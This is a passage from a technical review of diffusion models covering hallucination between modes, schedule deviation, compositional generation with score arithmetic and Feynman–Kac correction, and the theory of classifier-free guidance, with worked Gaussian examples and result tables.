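In text-conditioned versions of the compressed-image model, the rate of impossible outputs fell from 29.5% to 21.2% on hands and from 23.0% to 12.5% on digits. These models started from higher rates than their unconditional counterparts, so conditioning on text did not protect against impossible outputs.

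Oddly, the penalty reduced hallucinations least where the theory is clearest. On a two-dimensional grid of Gaussians, they fell only from 1.18% to 1.08%. In one dimension, they fell from 5.2 ± 1.9 to 2.7 ± 0.9 per 100,000 samples, but these ranges overlap. The penalty also improved general image quality in most of the comparisons, so part of its benefit on images may have little to do with gaps between modes. Too strong a penalty outweighed the ordinary training loss and raised the hallucination rate again.

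A trained model's score can also be sharpened during sampling, without retraining. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, subtract a multiple of the score's second derivative, which is large near the gaps between modes and small at the modes. Out of 100,000 samples, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two.

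On 1,000 pictures from the shapes dataset, the method reduced repeated shapes from 6.0% to 2.1% but increased blank images from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good pictures stayed at 92% because the two changes offset each other, though blank images are easier to spot than repeated shapes.

Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, point out that some interpolation is acceptable. A hand with a skin tone between those of two training examples is fine, but a hand halfway between two arrangements of fingers may not be. They therefore sharpen the score only between chosen groups of images. At each step, a classifier picks the group that the noisy sample most resembles, and the sampler pushes the sample towards it.

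This removed 74% of hallucinations on one shapes dataset, 73% on a second, and 45% on images of hands. Fixing the target group at the start removed 11% on the first shapes dataset and 18% on hands, and slightly increased hallucinations on the second shapes dataset. The method depends on choosing suitable groups, which is easy for triangles and squares but much harder for photographs of all kinds of subjects.

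Their comparison also casts doubt on an earlier method for detecting hallucinations. Aithal and colleagues found that D(y) keeps changing late in sampling for samples that end in a gap, and they used its variance as a filter. The filter removed 95% of hallucinations and kept 95% of good samples on the shapes pictures, and it removed 80% and kept 81% on hands. When Triaridis and colleagues used it to discard a tenth of the images, it removed only 12% and 18% of hallucinations on their two shapes datasets and 9% on hands, while discarding a tenth at random would remove about 10%. They had tuned the filter's settings, but their hands test used DDIM with 25 steps, and a short deterministic run may leave less late change in D(y) to detect.

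Even a perfectly sharp version of the learned score would leave other errors. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors with a low likelihood under the model, such as a ball that suddenly jumps across the frame, from those with a high likelihood, such as a ball that bounces higher each time. Steering samples towards the model's modes helps only with the low-likelihood errors.

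### Checking whether a conditional model still denoises

The output of a conditional network tends to vary smoothly in c as well as in y. *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects sampling. It describes a diffusion model by its flow, the velocity that carries samples from noise to data at each noise level. An ideal flow is a linear combination of the score and y, with coefficients that depend only on the noise level.

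Their measure, schedule deviation, compares a model with a perfect denoiser of the model's own outputs. Fix a condition c, generate many outputs and add noise to them at every level t from 0 to 1. This produces a path of distributions from the finished outputs to pure noise, along with the ideal flow that follows this path. Now take the distribution at level t and let the learned flow move it for an instant. Schedule deviation is the difference between the two rates of change, added up over all outputs:

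SD(c, t) = ∫ |∂p(learned)/∂t − ∂p(ideal)/∂t| dx

Summing over t gives the total schedule deviation at c. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this total is at least the average, over noise levels, of the total variation distance between the ideal path and the distributions the learned flow passes through. The two paths agree at both ends by construction, so they can differ only in between.

Schedule deviation is computed without training data or the true score, so it can't show whether the outputs are right. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that it may be unrelated to the distance between the model and the true data. A model that produced the same wrong picture for every prompt could have a schedule deviation of zero if it denoised that picture perfectly.

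Schedule deviation does affect the choice of sampler. DDPM and DDIM are equivalent only if the learned flow is a true denoiser, so when the deviation is large, they can't be assumed to produce the same outputs, even with tiny steps.

They ran three main experiments:

- For MNIST digits, the condition was a pair of coordinates on a map that places similar images close together. This stood in for the continuous vectors that represent a text prompt.
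- For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the condition was again a position on such a map.
- For a maze, the condition was a starting point and the output was a path to the centre, made up of 64 points. Shorter paths were more likely, and some starting points had several almost equally good routes.

Schedule deviation appeared in all of them, often at conditions with plenty of training data. Where it was high, the Wasserstein distance between DDPM and DDIM outputs was usually high too. On MNIST, larger networks reduced it only slightly, with diminishing returns across three sizes. More training data sometimes increased it. It also varied widely between equally common digits, which again suggests that the amount of data isn't the main cause.

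A much larger model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos, gave noisier and less conclusive results. These results come from a simplified version of the measure, because the full version requires derivatives that take a lot of computation for large images. It is therefore uncertain how far the finding extends to large image generators.

### Blending the flows of known conditions

Suppose that training covers only a few separate values of a one-dimensional condition, and that the network fits the correct flow exactly at each. Many flows do this, and they differ at the conditions in between. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that training selects the smoothest, meaning the flow whose second derivative with respect to c has the smallest total square. They prove that this flow is a weighted sum of the flows at the known conditions, with weights that depend only on c. For known conditions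 0 and 1, it is

v(y, c) = (1 − c) · v(y, 0) + c · v(y, 1)

At any fixed y and noise level, the flow has to pass through two given values, and the curve that bends least between them is a straight line. With more than two known conditions, the weights become cubic curves joined end to end.

The straight line continues outside the range, so at c = 1.5 the flow is 1.5 times the flow at condition 1 minus 0.5 times the flow at condition 0. Pfrommer and colleagues call the effect self-guidance because it resembles classifier-free guidance, which deliberately combines conditional and unconditional predictions. Other methods deliberately combine scores to satisfy several conditions at once, but here the combination arises unintentionally.

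Such a blend is generally not the denoising flow of any distribution. Suppose the outputs are Gaussian with mean 0 under both conditions, with variance 1 under condition 0 and variance 3 under condition 1. The score of a Gaussian with variance V is −y/V, so an equal blend of the two scores is

−½ · (1/1 + 1/3) · y = −y/1.5

This is the score of a Gaussian with variance 1.5. Adding noise with variance 1 raises the two original variances to 2 and 4, and the same calculation gives a blended variance of 2.67. But if the outputs had variance 1.5, the noisy outputs would have variance 2.5, so no single output distribution fits both noise levels. This problem doesn't arise in some cases, such as two Gaussians with equal variances, where the blend is a proper denoiser of a Gaussian halfway between them.

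Pfrommer and colleagues checked the theorem on outputs that are single numbers. The outputs lay near −1 under condition 0, and near 0 or 1 under condition 1. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.1. For conditions in between, a trained network behaved much like the linear blend. Its schedule deviation was close to zero at the two known conditions and grew as the condition moved away from them.

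At c = 0.5, once the noise is nearly gone, the two blended pushes cancel only at −0.5, halfway between −1 and 0, so samples collect around a value that neither known condition produces. The out-of-distribution condition leads to an out-of-distribution output even though the network is exactly right on all its training conditions. Whether −0.5 is a mistake depends on what the condition means. If the condition specifies a colour, a shade halfway between two known shades may be just what the user wants.

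Blending can also affect conditions that did occur in training. Another theorem assumes that the conditions are spread evenly over a region and that training minimises the usual loss plus λ times a penalty on how sharply the flow bends as the condition c varies. The resulting flow at each condition is a weighted combination of the ideal flows at other conditions, with more of the weight on nearby conditions as λ shrinks. If the ideal flow varies across conditions as a wave of frequency ξ, the penalty multiplies the wave's height by 1/(1 + λξ⁴). For the same λ, if one wave loses half its height, a wave of twice the frequency loses 94%.

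Real training has no such explicit penalty, so λ only stands in for a tendency the network already has. Still, the theorem suggests why more data may not help. The blending depends on how abruptly the right outputs change from one condition to the next. In the maze, two starting points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but need different routes, and the walls show clearly in the map of schedule deviation.

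## New combinations of familiar conditions

A model may have seen each part of a condition thousands of times without ever seeing the parts together. A laboratory can test 100 drugs one at a time in 100 experiments, but testing every pair takes another 4,950. A photo collection may contain many couches and coffee tables but no room with both. Compositional generation is the task of generating outputs for these missing combinations. The output should show both effects in full, unlike a blend of two known conditions, which falls somewhere between them.

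### A formula for the missing distribution

Suppose a model has learned what untreated cells look like, what they look like under drug A, and what they look like under drug B. Under some assumptions, these three distributions determine the distribution for both drugs together:

p(x|A, B) = p(x|A) · p(x|B) / (Z · p(x|0))

Here p(x|0) describes untreated cells, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Without the division by p(x|0), everything the drugs leave unchanged would count twice.

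Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) explain in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* when the formula holds. It holds, for example, in a causal chain where drug A changes only an early step, drug B changes only how a later step responds to that early step, and neither drug alters what the other does.

For example, suppose an early signal is active in 20% of untreated cells, and a later gene switches on in 50% of the cells with an active signal. Drug A raises the first figure to 80%, and drug B raises the second to 90%. The share of cells with both the signal and the gene active is 10% without treatment, 40% under A and 18% under B. For the two drugs together, the formula gives 0.40 · 0.18 / 0.10 = 0.72 (Z is 1 here), which equals 0.8 · 0.9.

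If drug A kept drug B out of the cell, the true share would be 40%, but the formula would still give 72%, and better sampling can't correct that error. Soiffer and colleagues take the formula as given and ask whether a diffusion model can sample from the distribution the formula defines.

### Two ways to miss the target

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so the score of the target is

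score under A + score under B − score without treatment

A conditional diffusion model provides all three. The naive method adds and subtracts them at every noise level and otherwise samples as usual. It requires no training on the combination.

One problem is that the formula for the scores holds for the clean distributions but generally not for the noisy ones, for the same reason that the earlier blend of two Gaussians did not match any single output distribution. Soiffer and colleagues call the result "inference-time approximation error", and it occurs even if the model has learned every score perfectly.

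The other problem is score estimation error. A network learns scores from samples of the known distributions, but the sampler may use them in regions where those distributions have almost no samples. The distance between the output and the true target is at most the sum of the two errors.

Gaussians show how large the approximation error can be. Take two known distributions with mean 0 and variances 0.1 and 10, and give each a weight of one half, so the target is proportional to √(p₁ · p₂). The weights multiply the scores, −y/0.1 and −y/10, so the target is a Gaussian with variance

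1 / (½ · 1/0.1 + ½ · 1/10) = 1/5.05 = 0.198

Soiffer and colleagues prove that the naive deterministic sampler produces a variance of √(0.1 · 10) = 1 instead, about five times too large. The sampler starts from noise with variance 1 and changes the logarithm of the variance at a rate that depends linearly on the score. Averaging the two scores averages the two rates, so the final log variance is the average of log 0.1 and log 10, which is 0. For variances of 0.01 and 100, the target variance is 0.02, but the sampler still produces 1.

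### What happens when the sampler is corrected

Feynman–Kac correction, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with the approximation error. It runs K samples, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight. At every step it copies high-weight particles and drops low-weight ones, and at the end it draws one particle. With K = 1 there is nothing to choose between, so the method is the same as naive sampling with fresh noise at each step.

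For two conditions and a control, the rate at which a particle's log weight changes simplifies to

g = −σ² · (s_A − s₀) · (s_B − s₀)

apart from a term that is the same for all particles. Here σ is the rate at which the process adds noise, s_A, s_B and s₀ are the scores at the particle's position, and the two brackets form a dot product. Each bracket is the extra push from one condition. If the pushes are perpendicular, g is zero and the naive sampler needs no correction. When a network supplies the scores, the brackets also contain its errors, and the method then selects particles partly by those errors.

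Soiffer and colleagues measured both errors on two-dimensional Gaussians centred at zero. Condition A had variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and condition B had the reverse. They varied the control's variance, which was the same in both directions. When it is 1, each condition changes the variance in only one direction, and the target is wide in both. If the control variance is raised to 1.1, each condition changes the variance in both directions, so the effects overlap.

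The table gives the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance from the target, averaged over 30 runs, as the number of particles rises from 1 to 256. This distance compares two sets of points along many random lines. The learned scores come from a network trained on 10,000 samples.

| Control variance | Target variance | Effects | Exact scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Separate | 0.035 → 0.035 | 0.075 → 0.078 |
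| 20 | 0.95 | Overlapping | 0.066 → 0.033 | 0.096 → 0.079 |
| 1 | 10 | Separate | 0.112 → 0.114 | 0.395 → 2.821 |
| 1.1 | 5.24 | Overlapping | 0.638 → 0.082 | 0.852 → 2.832 |

When the control variance is 10 or 20, the target lies well inside the region the training data cover. The correction then works as intended, or makes almost no difference if the effects are separate.

When the control variance is 1 or 1.1, much of the target lies where the training data are sparse. For a control variance of 1, points more than 3 from zero in both directions make up 12% of the target but less than 0.1% of the samples under either condition. With overlapping effects, the correction cut the error from 0.64 to 0.08 when it used exact scores, but raised it from 0.85 to 2.83 when it used learned ones. A sampler that returned the point zero every time would have a lower error, 2.29. The error with learned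 scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.36.

More training data reduced the naive sampler's error. In the third setting, the error fell from 0.97 with 100 samples to 0.39 with 10,000, still above the 0.11 obtained with exact scores.

The correction isn't always harmful outside the training data. On a target built from mixtures of Gaussians, using 16 particles reduced the error with learned scores from 3.96 to 2.17, but using 256 raised it to 2.67. With exact scores, the error kept falling, from 4.21 to 1.47. The two errors trade off, and the best number of particles depends on how good the scores are.

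Soiffer and colleagues go further and conjecture that, in certain settings, no technique applied only during sampling can efficiently produce the target from an ordinary conditional diffusion model. They don't prove this. In their experiments, one correction method failed with one way of weighting the known distributions, but other methods might work. The conjecture also doesn't rule out changes to training, and the same sampler succeeded on the Gaussians once it had the right scores.

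### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

They repeated the comparison with pictures of rooms, which they made with a text-to-image model and then filtered. Each room was empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. The second object was either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall well away from the couch, or a coffee table, which takes up floor space that the couch could also occupy.

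In the first version, the control data contained all four kinds of room equally often, and 49% of the images under each object's condition showed both objects. The naive sampler usually combined couches and paintings correctly but sometimes left one out. It often failed to show a couch and a coffee table together, and often warped them. With 16 particles, both objects appeared with either pair.

In the second version, rooms with both objects made up only 1.7% of the images under each condition. Couches and paintings occasionally appeared together, but couches and coffee tables never did. The correction didn't help and tended to warp the furniture more.

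Soiffer and colleagues state that the second version's target consists almost entirely of rooms with both objects, but this doesn't follow from the proportions they give. The control was 95% empty rooms and 1.7% of each other kind, and each object's condition was 95% rooms with that object alone and 1.7% of each other kind. The formula gives a room with only a couch a weight of 0.95 · 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95, and the same for a room with only the second object. A room with both gets 0.017 · 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017, which is less than 1% of the total. Unless the proportions are misprinted, a correct sampler would almost always show just one object, so only the warping counts as a failure. The paper also shows example images without counting how often each outcome occurred, so the Gaussian experiments are much stronger evidence.

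### Effects on separate parts of the output

The naive method does work in one important case. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls a set of distributions factorised conditionals if the coordinates of the output, such as the pixels of an image, divide into separate blocks with the following properties:

- Each condition changes only its own block and leaves the others as they are in the control.
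- The blocks are independent of each other.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that, in this case, combining the scores gives the right distribution and the sampler with fresh noise draws from it correctly. Diffusion adds noise to every coordinate separately, so the blocks stay independent at every noise level. The push from A acts on one block and the push from B on another, so the two pushes are perpendicular and g is zero. The sampler works without any information about where the blocks are. The result also holds if the separation appears only after a rotation of the coordinates, so in principle it could cover conditions such as the style and the subject of a painting.

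The theorem assumes exact scores. With learned scores, the naive sampler's error in the third row of the table is 0.395, over three times its error with exact scores, even though the effects are perfectly separate. Objects in a photograph are also rarely independent, because one can hide another or cast a shadow on it.

### How training affects new combinations

Instead of combining scores, one can give a single network the whole condition, such as "three red spheres", and rely on what it learned from other combinations. Several experiments with artificial images have tested which kinds of training let the network generate new combinations correctly.

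The variety of combinations in the training data strongly affects how well a model handles new ones. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on simple shapes with known properties such as colour and size. Models that saw a few images each of many combinations did better on new combinations than models that saw many images each of a few combinations.

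In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) held out a growing number of pairs from a ten-by-ten grid, such as ten colours by ten counts. Every colour and count still appeared in training, and the total number of images stayed about the same. As they held out more pairs, the models' ability to generate the missing ones collapsed. Matching colours to objects was the easiest task, counting was harder, and placing one object at a given angle from another was the hardest.

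A combination of familiar values is still easier in one respect than a value outside the training range. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew unseen radii within this range correctly 97% of the time, but radii outside it only 52%. They succeeded at 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference outside the range.

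For counting, they trained on two to seven circles and tested on zero, one, eight and nine. Accuracy averaged 52.5%, but it varied so much between the three training runs (± 34.5 points) that the average isn't very informative. One run failed on every new count except zero. Using an older network design, the U-Net, raised accuracy on new counts to 80% but lowered it on new rotation angles from 68% to 11%.

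When one property in a condition was outside its range, the others usually stayed correct, but an unfamiliar position could also make the size, rotation and shape wrong.

The training objective can make a large difference too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares models that predict continuous values with models that choose from a fixed list of image tokens. Its simplest dataset has shapes with three properties: large or small, red or blue, circle or triangle. The models trained on a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. The other four differ from the nearest training example in one or two properties.

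The clearest comparison is between two autoregressive models, one that predicted tokens and one that predicted continuous values. A generated shape counted as correct only if a classifier recognised all three requested properties.

| Model predicts | Seen combinations | One property changed | Two properties changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 86.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Continuous values | 90.2% | 64.1% | 46.9% |

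Choosing the three properties at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the token model did worse than chance on the hardest combination. The results counted against other explanations. Diffusion models handled new combinations whether or not the images had first passed through a compressor that uses tokens, and hiding parts of the image during training didn't prevent success. Adding a continuous training target to a token model recovered some of the lost performance.

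Farid and colleagues found the same pattern in faces, simulated videos and driving scenes, though both kinds of model were only modestly accurate on the driving scenes. They can only speculate about the cause. A continuous objective isn't enough by itself, because Jeong and colleagues' diffusion models still failed once too many pairs were missing.

Finally, the condition has to describe the image fully during training. Farid and colleagues gave their diffusion model the exact hue and size of each shape, and it learned to generate all the new combinations. When they replaced these numbers with coarse labels such as "red", some combinations failed. Leaving out each property at random 10% of the time usually prevented the model from generating new combinations, and doing both gave the worst results. A typical mistake was to draw a large red triangle, which was in the training data, instead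 of a large blue one. The model got complete conditions when it generated these images, so the failures came from incomplete conditions during training.

A new combination, such as a digit 1 with a hole in it, may also contradict what the training data suggest. *PFlow-T* (Khilar, 2026) presents a model for handwritten digits that starts from an image with its holes filled in and learns to reopen them. The model produced the requested number of holes in 92.0% of such cases, compared with 9.7% for a standard diffusion model that received a description of the holes. But the standard model also failed on ordinary requests, with 3.2% correct for one hole and 0% for two. It had hardly learned to use the description, so the comparison provides little evidence about new combinations.

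### Prompts for text-to-image systems

Captions give text-to-image models the kind of incomplete information that caused trouble in these experiments. For example, the caption "a small circle" could describe circles of many sizes and doesn't specify the colour. When Farid and colleagues replaced exact properties with text, they saw the same weaknesses.

Older systems already handled simple prompts well. Jeong and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, scored above 80% on the GenEval benchmark's prompts for a single object, including those that specify its colour. It often scored below 50% on prompts with several objects, which test counting, matching colours to objects and relative position. GenEval checks whether an image contains what its prompt asked for.

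More recently, Sethi and colleagues tested eight pre-trained text-to-image models. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. This test differs from GenEval, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress since 2024. The results do suggest that models follow requests for single objects more reliably than requests for exact counts and sizes.

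Part of the difficulty may come from uneven data. Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 was more accurate on counts that appear more often in a large collection of web captions. However, their controlled experiments suggest that crowded scenes are the main cause. With small training sets, crowded scenes hurt accuracy more than an uneven mix of examples did, especially for counting. With enough data, the models learned each colour, count and position reliably, even in scenes with several objects. More data can therefore fix poorly learned concepts, but it doesn't make up for combinations missing from the training set. Stable Diffusion 3's counting remained brittle after fine-tuning on their data.

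### Cells under treatments no one has tried

Biologists want to use models to predict how cells will respond to a drug or a genetic change before running the experiment. The model usually receives a description of the treatment, such as the drug's molecular structure, so a new drug can be a new combination of familiar chemical features.

In a 2025 benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, deep-learning models often failed to beat simple baselines on treatments they hadn't seen, according to *Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* (Rubbi, Akbarnejad and colleagues, 2026). Models may, for example, produce an average response that lacks the effects specific to the new treatment.

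Rubbi and colleagues attribute the problem to the starting noise. Ordinary flow matching starts from the same Gaussian for every treatment, and they argue that this makes the model effectively learn each treatment separately. Their method instead predicts a starting mixture of Gaussians for each treatment and learns short paths from that mixture to the observed cells. Similar treatments get similar starting distributions, so the flow has less to correct.

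They report better results than ordinary flow matching on eight datasets, including gene activity in single cells and microscope images of drug-treated cells. But they compare their method mainly with other flow-matching models, so it's unclear whether it beats the simple baselines that outperformed earlier models.

Their explanation also seems too strong. One network with shared weights doesn't learn its conditions independently, and Soiffer and colleagues found that sharing often helps. When they trained a separate network for each condition, the naive sampler's error in the third row of the Gaussian table rose from 0.39 to 0.76. But separate networks did better on the mixture target outside the training data.

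The new method assumes that treatments with similar descriptions produce similar responses, but two drugs with nearly the same structure can act very differently. Rubbi and colleagues also assume that new treatments come from the same distribution as the training treatments, so they don't try to handle drugs from an entirely new chemical family.

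## How guidance and temperature change what is sampled

Diffusion models for images rarely sample from the conditional distribution they have learned, even for ordinary conditions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the rule that most of them use instead. At every sampling step, the network makes one prediction with the condition and one without it, and the sampler uses

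guided prediction = γ · (conditional prediction) + (1 − γ) · (unconditional prediction)

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger γ exaggerates its difference from the unconditional prediction. If the conditional prediction for some pixel is 5 and the unconditional one is 4, γ = 3 gives 3 · 5 − 2 · 4 = 7. Guidance strengthens a single condition, although similar arithmetic can combine scores to reach new conditions. One network can make both predictions if training replaces the condition with a blank label in 10% to 20% of the examples. Each sampling step then takes two runs of the network.

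### What guidance gains

Guidance makes images look better and match their condition more closely. Earlier generators could already trade variety for quality, for example by restricting the range of the starting noise in an adversarial network. The obvious equivalents in a diffusion model, such as scaling the score or adding less noise during sampling, produce blurry images.

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. The Inception score in the table is high when a classifier recognises each image with confidence and the images together cover many classes. It doesn't detect a lack of variety within a class. (They write the rule with w = γ − 1, so their strengths are lower by 1.)

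| γ | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

Stronger guidance kept making the images easier to recognise, but beyond about γ = 1.3 their overall distribution moved away from the data. Strongly guided images also had less variety and oversaturated colours.

Sampling with γ = 1.3 works better than with γ = 1, which is odd because a perfect conditional model would match the data best without guidance. Mild guidance must therefore be compensating for errors in the learned model. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, suggest that it steers sampling away from the boundaries between classes, where the right output is hard to learn, and show this on one-dimensional data. They also studied the older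 form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers sampling. When that classifier was poor, a noticeable share of the samples for one class ended up in the other.

### The density that guidance is said to sample

The usual explanation is that guidance samples from a tilted density, which Bayes' rule lets us write in two ways:

p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

Suppose two images are equally common in the data, and the label "bird" has probability 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Under the condition "bird", the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second at γ = 1 and 3.4 times as likely at γ = 3.

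As with combined conditions, the guided score is correct for clean outputs but generally not for noisy ones. Correct sampling requires tilting the clean distribution and then adding noise, but guidance tilts distributions that already contain noise.

Gaussians show the size of the error. Suppose all outputs together have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs under condition c have mean 0 and variance 0.5. At γ = 3, the clean tilted density has the score

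3 · (−y/0.5) − 2 · (−y/1) = −4y

and a variance of 0.25. Adding noise with variance 1 raises this to 1.25, so the correct score is −0.8y. Guidance combines the noisy variances 1.5 and 2 instead, which gives −3y/1.5 + 2y/2 = −y. It pulls the sample towards the centre a quarter too strongly.

These errors accumulate over the sampling steps. With exact scores and tiny steps, the deterministic sampler produces a variance of 0.5^γ in this example, whereas the tilted density has a variance of 1/(γ + 1).

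| γ | Variance of the tilted density | Variance of the guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, use Gaussians of this kind to prove that no single output distribution fits the guided scores at every noise level. They also work out what is missing:

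correct score(y) = guided score(y) + (γ − 1) · ∇R(y)

R(y) is a Rényi divergence of order γ. It compares the clean outputs that could have produced y under the condition with those that could have produced it without the condition:

R(y) = 1/(γ − 1) · log Σ p(x|y, c)^γ · p(x|y)^(1−γ)

The extra term pushes samples towards values of y where these two distributions differ most, which counteracts crowding. In the Gaussian example it is 0.2y, which pushes samples away from the centre. Under suitable assumptions, the term shrinks in proportion to the noise variance as the noise disappears, so guidance goes wrong mainly at medium and high noise levels.

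### Two classes that never overlap

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple counterexample with two equally common classes that have no outputs in common. For example, the first class could contain numbers from 1 to 2 and the second numbers from −2 to −1. A number between 1 and 2 then belongs to the first class with probability 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the tilted density for the first class equals p(x|c) for every positive γ. If guidance sampled from this density, changing γ would have no effect.

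Guided samples move towards 2, the end farthest from the other class, because noise makes the classes overlap. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a noisy value of 1 came from the first class with probability 68%, and a noisy value of 2 with probability 81%. Guidance pushes samples towards values where the class is more certain, so it pushes them towards 2, even though the class of every clean number is certain.

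Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for large γ, nearly all samples fall in a strip just below 2. The bound on the strip's width shrinks slowly, as 1/√(log γ), but variety within the class still disappears in the limit. The samples become extreme examples of their class, which need not be the most typical ones.

On the way there, a strongly guided sample goes past 2 and then comes back. Few noisy training examples lie beyond 2, so the learned score is unreliable in that region. In a second theorem, Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which a score error ε, however small, sends nearly all samples outside the support of the data once guidance is strong enough. The guidance strength needed grows only as √(log log(1/ε)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ less than doubles it.

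The theorem describes a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. Still, it may explain why very strong guidance distorts images. For data like these, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the largest γ at which samples do not overshoot and return.

### An exact solution for several modes

These results use the exact unconditional distribution, but real networks learn it poorly. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that unconditional images look much worse than conditional ones. They therefore model the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian and the conditional one as a mixture of Gaussians. Each mode of the mixture has the same covariance as the unconditional Gaussian and lies equally far from its centre, with distance scaled by that covariance.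 Their model also covers a variant of guidance that replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a weaker conditional network.

Under these assumptions, the guided flow is also the flow of a wider mixture, with modes γ times as far from the centre and γ times the variance. But the flow produces this mixture only if the starting noise also has γ times the usual variance. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, so it rarely draws the extreme starting points, and the outputs they lead to become rarer. The guided density is therefore the wider mixture multiplied by a weight:

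W(x) = γ^(n/2) · exp(−(γ − 1)/(2γ) · |z(x)|²)

Here n is the number of dimensions and z(x) is the starting noise that leads to x, with its length measured in units of the shared covariance. The weight is largest at the output the sampler reaches from zero noise.

In their one-dimensional example, the conditional distribution has two equally likely modes at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. At γ = 3, the wider mixture has modes at −9 and 9, each with variance 3. The weight is seven times as large one standard deviation below 9 as one standard deviation above it, which skews that mode towards 0. The table below describes the positive outputs.

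| Distribution | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Tilted density, γ = 3 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Guided samples, γ = 3 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

Without guidance, hardly any output exceeds 7, but with γ = 3 more than three quarters of the positive outputs do. Guidance has magnified the feature that distinguishes the condition, much as it oversaturates colours in images. By symmetry, zero noise produces an output of 0. The weight peaks at 0, but the wider mixture has almost no density there, so the samples are skewed towards 0 but do not cluster around it.

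Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, however large γ is, the weight never becomes narrower than a Gaussian with the covariance of a single mode, so the samples can't all collapse onto one point. This bound depends on the shared covariance, which they concede is unrealistic because unconditional outputs should vary more than those in a single mode. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the unconditional variance was twice the conditional one, the guided variance is 0.5^γ, which approaches zero as γ grows.

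They tested the predictions on two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2 Klein, and on class-conditional models that they trained on ImageNet. For each condition and guidance strength, they generated 10,000 images and tracked clusters of similar ones. Stronger guidance moved the clusters away from the unconditional mean, while randomly chosen directions showed no net effect. This shift is weak evidence, because they chose each cluster's direction by looking at where the cluster ended up at γ = 12. The clusters also developed a longer tail towards the centre, as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence.

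To test the concentration, they used FLUX.2 Klein and prompts that produced two alternatives fairly evenly, such as a subject facing left or right. Starting from zero noise often produced badly distorted images, so they removed only the large-scale structure from the noise and noted which alternative appeared. Then they generated 512 ordinary images per prompt at each guidance strength γ. The share of images with that alternative grew with γ, but the other alternative still appeared at γ = 12. Their main results show the five prompts with the largest increases, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

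### Samplers that aim at the intended distribution

Adding fresh noise at each step, as DDPM does, does not make guided sampling draw from the tilted density. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that neither guided DDPM nor guided DDIM samples from that density, and that the two sample from different distributions.

Moufad and colleagues use the fact that their missing term is small at low noise. Their sampler first generates an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with guidance. The amount of noise is a compromise. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the samples start with a variance of 0.5 and the target is 0.25.

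| Standard deviation of the added noise | Variance after two rounds | Variance after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

With little noise, the sampler takes many rounds to reach the right distribution, while more noise makes it settle quickly on one that is too narrow.

Moufad and colleagues used two rounds for images of 512 × 512 pixels. The table gives their results for the larger of two ImageNet models. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

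| Method | Fréchet inception distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guidance | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Guidance at middle noise levels only | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
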